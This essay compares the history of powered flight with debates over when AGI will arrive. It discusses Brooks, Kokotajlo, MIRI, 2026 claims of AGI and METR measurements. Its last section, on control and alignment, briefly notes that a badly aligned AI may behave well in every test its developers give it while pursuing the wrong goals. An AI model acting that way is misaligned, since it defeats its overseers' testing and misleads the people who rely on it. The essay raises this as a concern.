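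Brooks compares human-level intelligence to the Moon. A better aeroplane can't get there, because a rocket works on different principles. Nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence is to reach, just as someone on an unfamiliar planet might not know how strong its gravity is. On a planet as dense as the Earth but twice as wide, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not get people into orbit. On a planet four times as wide, they might never be enough. Brooks concludes that a hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI will not reach human level.

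Brooks's analogy makes his view clear but doesn't support it, and he admits that he held the view first and looked for the analogy afterwards. An engineer can prove that an aeroplane won't reach the Moon. Lift is proportional to air density, so in a vacuum a wing produces no lift at any speed. Brooks names no quantity in deep learning that falls to zero on the way to human intelligence. One reader of his essay objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while many useful kinds of machine lie between today's AI and a human mind.

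Even taken at face value, the analogy implies a shorter wait than Brooks estimates, since people landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wrights first flew.

### Kokotajlo's graph

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post is the most detailed use of flight to argue that AGI may come soon. Kokotajlo imagines a debate in which an optimist called Shorty and a sceptic called Longs each make parallel arguments about flight and AI.

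| | Flight in the late 1800s | AI in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Birds | Human brains |
| Key variables | Engine power and weight | Size of the neural network and length of training |
| Milestone | Engines match bird muscle in power for their weight | A network as large as a brain trains for as long as a human lifetime |
| Optimist's forecast | Flight within a few years of the milestone | Human-level AI within a few years of the milestone |
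| Sceptic's objection | Nobody knows how birds soar or steer | Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data |

He thinks objections like the sceptic's are nearly worthless, because evolution makes things complicated whether or not a simple design would work. Even if a plain network ten times the size of a brain, with ten times the training, were enough for human-level AI, people would still have evolved the brains they have, because a brain that large would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. Evolution produced a smaller, more complicated brain instead, but an engineer with plenty of computing power could build the larger, simpler network.

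Kokotajlo said that a good objection must show that AI needs some property of the brain and that researchers won't find out how to reproduce it soon after they have enough computing power. He took data efficiency as an example. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, but this proves nothing by itself, since aeroplanes are less energy-efficient than birds and still fly. Someone could add that jobs such as running a company offer too few examples for a slow learner, and that decades of work on the problem have failed. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about control in flight, and would have been wrong.

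Kokotajlo hired Amogh Nanjajjar to collect data on old engines, and plotted their power-to-weight ratios against the date. The ratio rose steadily, and flight was achieved at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he had any data. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not the decade in which it was invented.

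Kokotajlo acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines. Most of the steam figures give the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half of it. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species.

Kokotajlo understates the importance of the locomotives. A locomotive of about 1886 weighed 200 pounds per horsepower, but within six years Ader and Maxim had steam plants that weighed only 7 or 8 pounds per horsepower. Kokotajlo says the Wrights' engine, at 15, was close to bird muscle. Engines built for flight had therefore passed his milestone by about 1890, and the first powered flight followed about 13 years later. Someone who predicted in 1890 that flight was "a few years" away would have been roughly right, but too optimistic.

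Light engines were also partly a result of the effort to fly. Maxim and Manly made theirs light for use in aeroplanes, so the curve on the graph depended in part on the inventors' own work.

In those 13 years the missing pieces were mostly control and good wings. Kokotajlo writes that control "turned out to be insufficiently difficult", which is true only on a scale of decades. Lack of control killed Lilienthal and caused Ader, Maxim and Langley to fail, though all three had enough power.

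His claim about the decade is better supported, at least for delays. Without the Wrights, the first flight of about a minute would probably have come between 1907 and 1911, a delay of less than ten years. But this estimate removes only the Wrights and keeps Cayley's fixed wing, Lilienthal's measurements and Chanute's truss, which were insights too. Powered flight might also have come about a decade earlier, soon after 1890, if someone had worked out control in the 1870s on gliders, which needed no engine.

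The choice of bird muscle is another weak point. Cayley used almost the same criterion in 1809, when he held that an engine stronger for its weight than a man's muscle would be enough, and he was 94 years too early. In Kokotajlo's notes, human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power of bird muscle of the same weight. Cayley's proposed engine was about eleven times as heavy for its power as the Wrights'. Birds are a more sensible standard than people because they fly, but physics does not require an engine to match them. The power needed depends on the wing and the propeller, and an engine like the Wrights' could not have lifted its own weight in Santos-Dumont's aeroplane.

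AI forecasters have at least as much freedom to choose a benchmark. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so nobody can say exactly when AI passes his milestone.

Readers of the post raised other difficulties, and one offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Stars prove that fusion works, and physicists know that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, yet nobody has a commercial fusion power station. The case resembles that of flight but has so far had the opposite result, which is good evidence that knowing the key variables does not determine when a technology will arrive.

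Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-like intelligence evolved once, so intelligence may be the harder problem. Moravec had already offered a counterargument in 1976, noting that octopuses, crows and mammals evolved clever behaviour separately. Only humans built a technological civilisation, though, and it is hard to know how much of the difficulty lies in that last step.

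A reader also caught a mistake in Kokotajlo's post. To show that ample power makes good design unnecessary, he had imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight hung low to keep it upright. But low weight doesn't right a tilted craft, because the rotors tilt with it and their thrust still passes through the centre of gravity. Some inventors before the Wrights had hung the weight low for the same reason. Kokotajlo called the mistake embarrassing but still stands by the post. The mistake counts a little against him, because it concerned balance, the part of the problem he thought power could make easy.

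Kokotajlo himself called flight weak evidence. He wanted somebody to survey other attempts to build things that already existed in nature, and thought that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence for an early date for artificial general intelligence.

### Wilbur's fifty years as a warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, uses flight to argue that nobody can predict when such AI will arrive. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* begins with Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark that powered flight was fifty years away, then cites the many forecasts that fusion power was twenty years away. It argues that scientists are better at judging whether a technology is possible, and what it will be like, than when it will arrive. Governments that want to stop superintelligence, AI far beyond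 human ability, would therefore have to act before they know how much time is left.

Wilbur's remark is weak support for MIRI's claim, since he made it on the train home from a bad season and spent the following autumn measuring wings. Flight is also an awkward example of scientists judging possibility well, because Kelvin and Newcomb, both eminent scientists, were wrong about whether it was possible. Chanute fits the claim better, since he foresaw fixed, arched wings and gave no date.

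The history supports a narrower version of the argument. By the end of 1902, only the few people who had seen the Wrights' glider fly and understood what they saw could have made a good forecast.

MIRI offers a guess but says it has no formal method. It would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years, but not if it arrived in two or five.

### Has AGI already taken off?

In 2026 prominent people began to announce that AGI had arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the claim to a podcaster in March. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

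A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, and pointed out that neither man had defined AGI and that no test is generally accepted. In one recent test, ARC-AGI-3, an AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning available from one request to the next. Deciding which score counts is rather like deciding whether the Wrights' rail and headwind counted as help. The makers of the test say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

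In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser shows how widely definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach, an early user of the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early user, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

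A satire from the webcomic *Dresden Codak*, praised by Boing Boing (2010), mocks sceptics who keep changing the definition. Its bird experts define true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings", which no aeroplane can satisfy. The criticism applies to anyone who requires a machine to think by the same mechanism as a brain. Hayes, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, similarly rejects passing for a human as a sensible goal for AI. But the satire does not answer people who cite what the machines fail to do as a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived.

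Rival claims to the first sustained, controlled flight with a person aboard fall within three years of the Wright brothers' 1903 flight. The dates given for AGI already range from 2023 or earlier to some unknown year in the future. They vary more because AGI is a matter of breadth. A single good flight can establish that a machine flies, but a machine may have to succeed at thousands of different tasks before everyone agrees that it is AGI.

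### The older arguments in late 2026

By late 2026 AI was very strong but uneven. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

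Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models also still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions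 that people find easy.

These results count against Brooks's analogy. The same month, Anthropic's model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a famous problem about prime numbers. Deep learning has gone much further than the aeroplanes of 1910 would suggest, and has not yet met a barrier like the one a vacuum poses to aeroplanes. It may still meet one, but the analogy gives no way of recognising it.

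Zador and colleagues expected matching animals' perception and movement to be most of the work, with a much smaller step from there to human-level intelligence. AI has developed in nearly the opposite order, proving the theorem before it could reliably count mugs. Their point about goals still holds. A machine can be better than people at mathematics and worse at seeing, much as an airliner flies faster than an eagle but can't land on a branch. George's complaint about brittle systems also still holds, though failures are now much rarer than when a change in brightness could ruin a system's play in a game.

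The unevenness does not show that AGI is far off. The Wrights attempted about 150 take-offs up to October 1905 and landed successfully about 100 times, a rate of about 67%, far below 85.8%. Their aircraft became reliable only after it had first flown, and by then the brothers knew what was wrong with it.

Kokotajlo's optimist has done better than his sceptic. Nobody has solved the problem of data efficiency, as Bach's complaint shows, but models have become extremely capable anyway. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will start in 2027. That estimate is based on progress in automating AI research, which has no counterpart in the analogy with flight.

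Probably the largest gap in the comparison is that AI now does part of the research on AI, whereas an aeroplane did not help anyone design the next aeroplane. Before 1906, patents for flight grew no faster than other patents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which leaves outsiders in a position like that of 1902, when the best evidence about flight was in the Wrights' notebooks.

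### Control and alignment

Before the Wrights, most inventors worked on engines and left control for later. Many people now worry that AI companies are likewise putting off alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Writers on AI seem to have made little use of this parallel.

The closest argument is in *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how AI systems develop during training instead of patching them afterwards. One example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model. *Position* likens this to early flight experiments, in which designers adjusted wings by trial and error without understanding lift. The Wrights improved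 on this by measuring, but flight became predictable engineering only with modern aerodynamics.

That account is broadly right, but it overstates how much the first aeroplanes owed to theory. The Wrights had a practical machine by 1905, built using tables of measurements and without a theory of why wings lift. They never properly understood its instability in pitch, and managed it with practice and extra weight at the front. This suggests that people can build a powerful technology, and control it tolerably well, before they understand it.

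A more important difference is that neglecting control held back an inventor's own progress, while neglecting alignment may lose an AI company little time. An aeroplane without control cannot stay up, so whoever solved control got ahead. An AI system can be very capable and still pursue the wrong goals. Failures of control were also easy to see, as when Lilienthal's glider stalled and fell in front of witnesses, whereas a badly aligned AI may behave well in every test its developers give it. The Wrights could limit the danger by practising a few feet above soft sand, but a badly aligned AI that many people rely on could do far more harm than a crashed glider.
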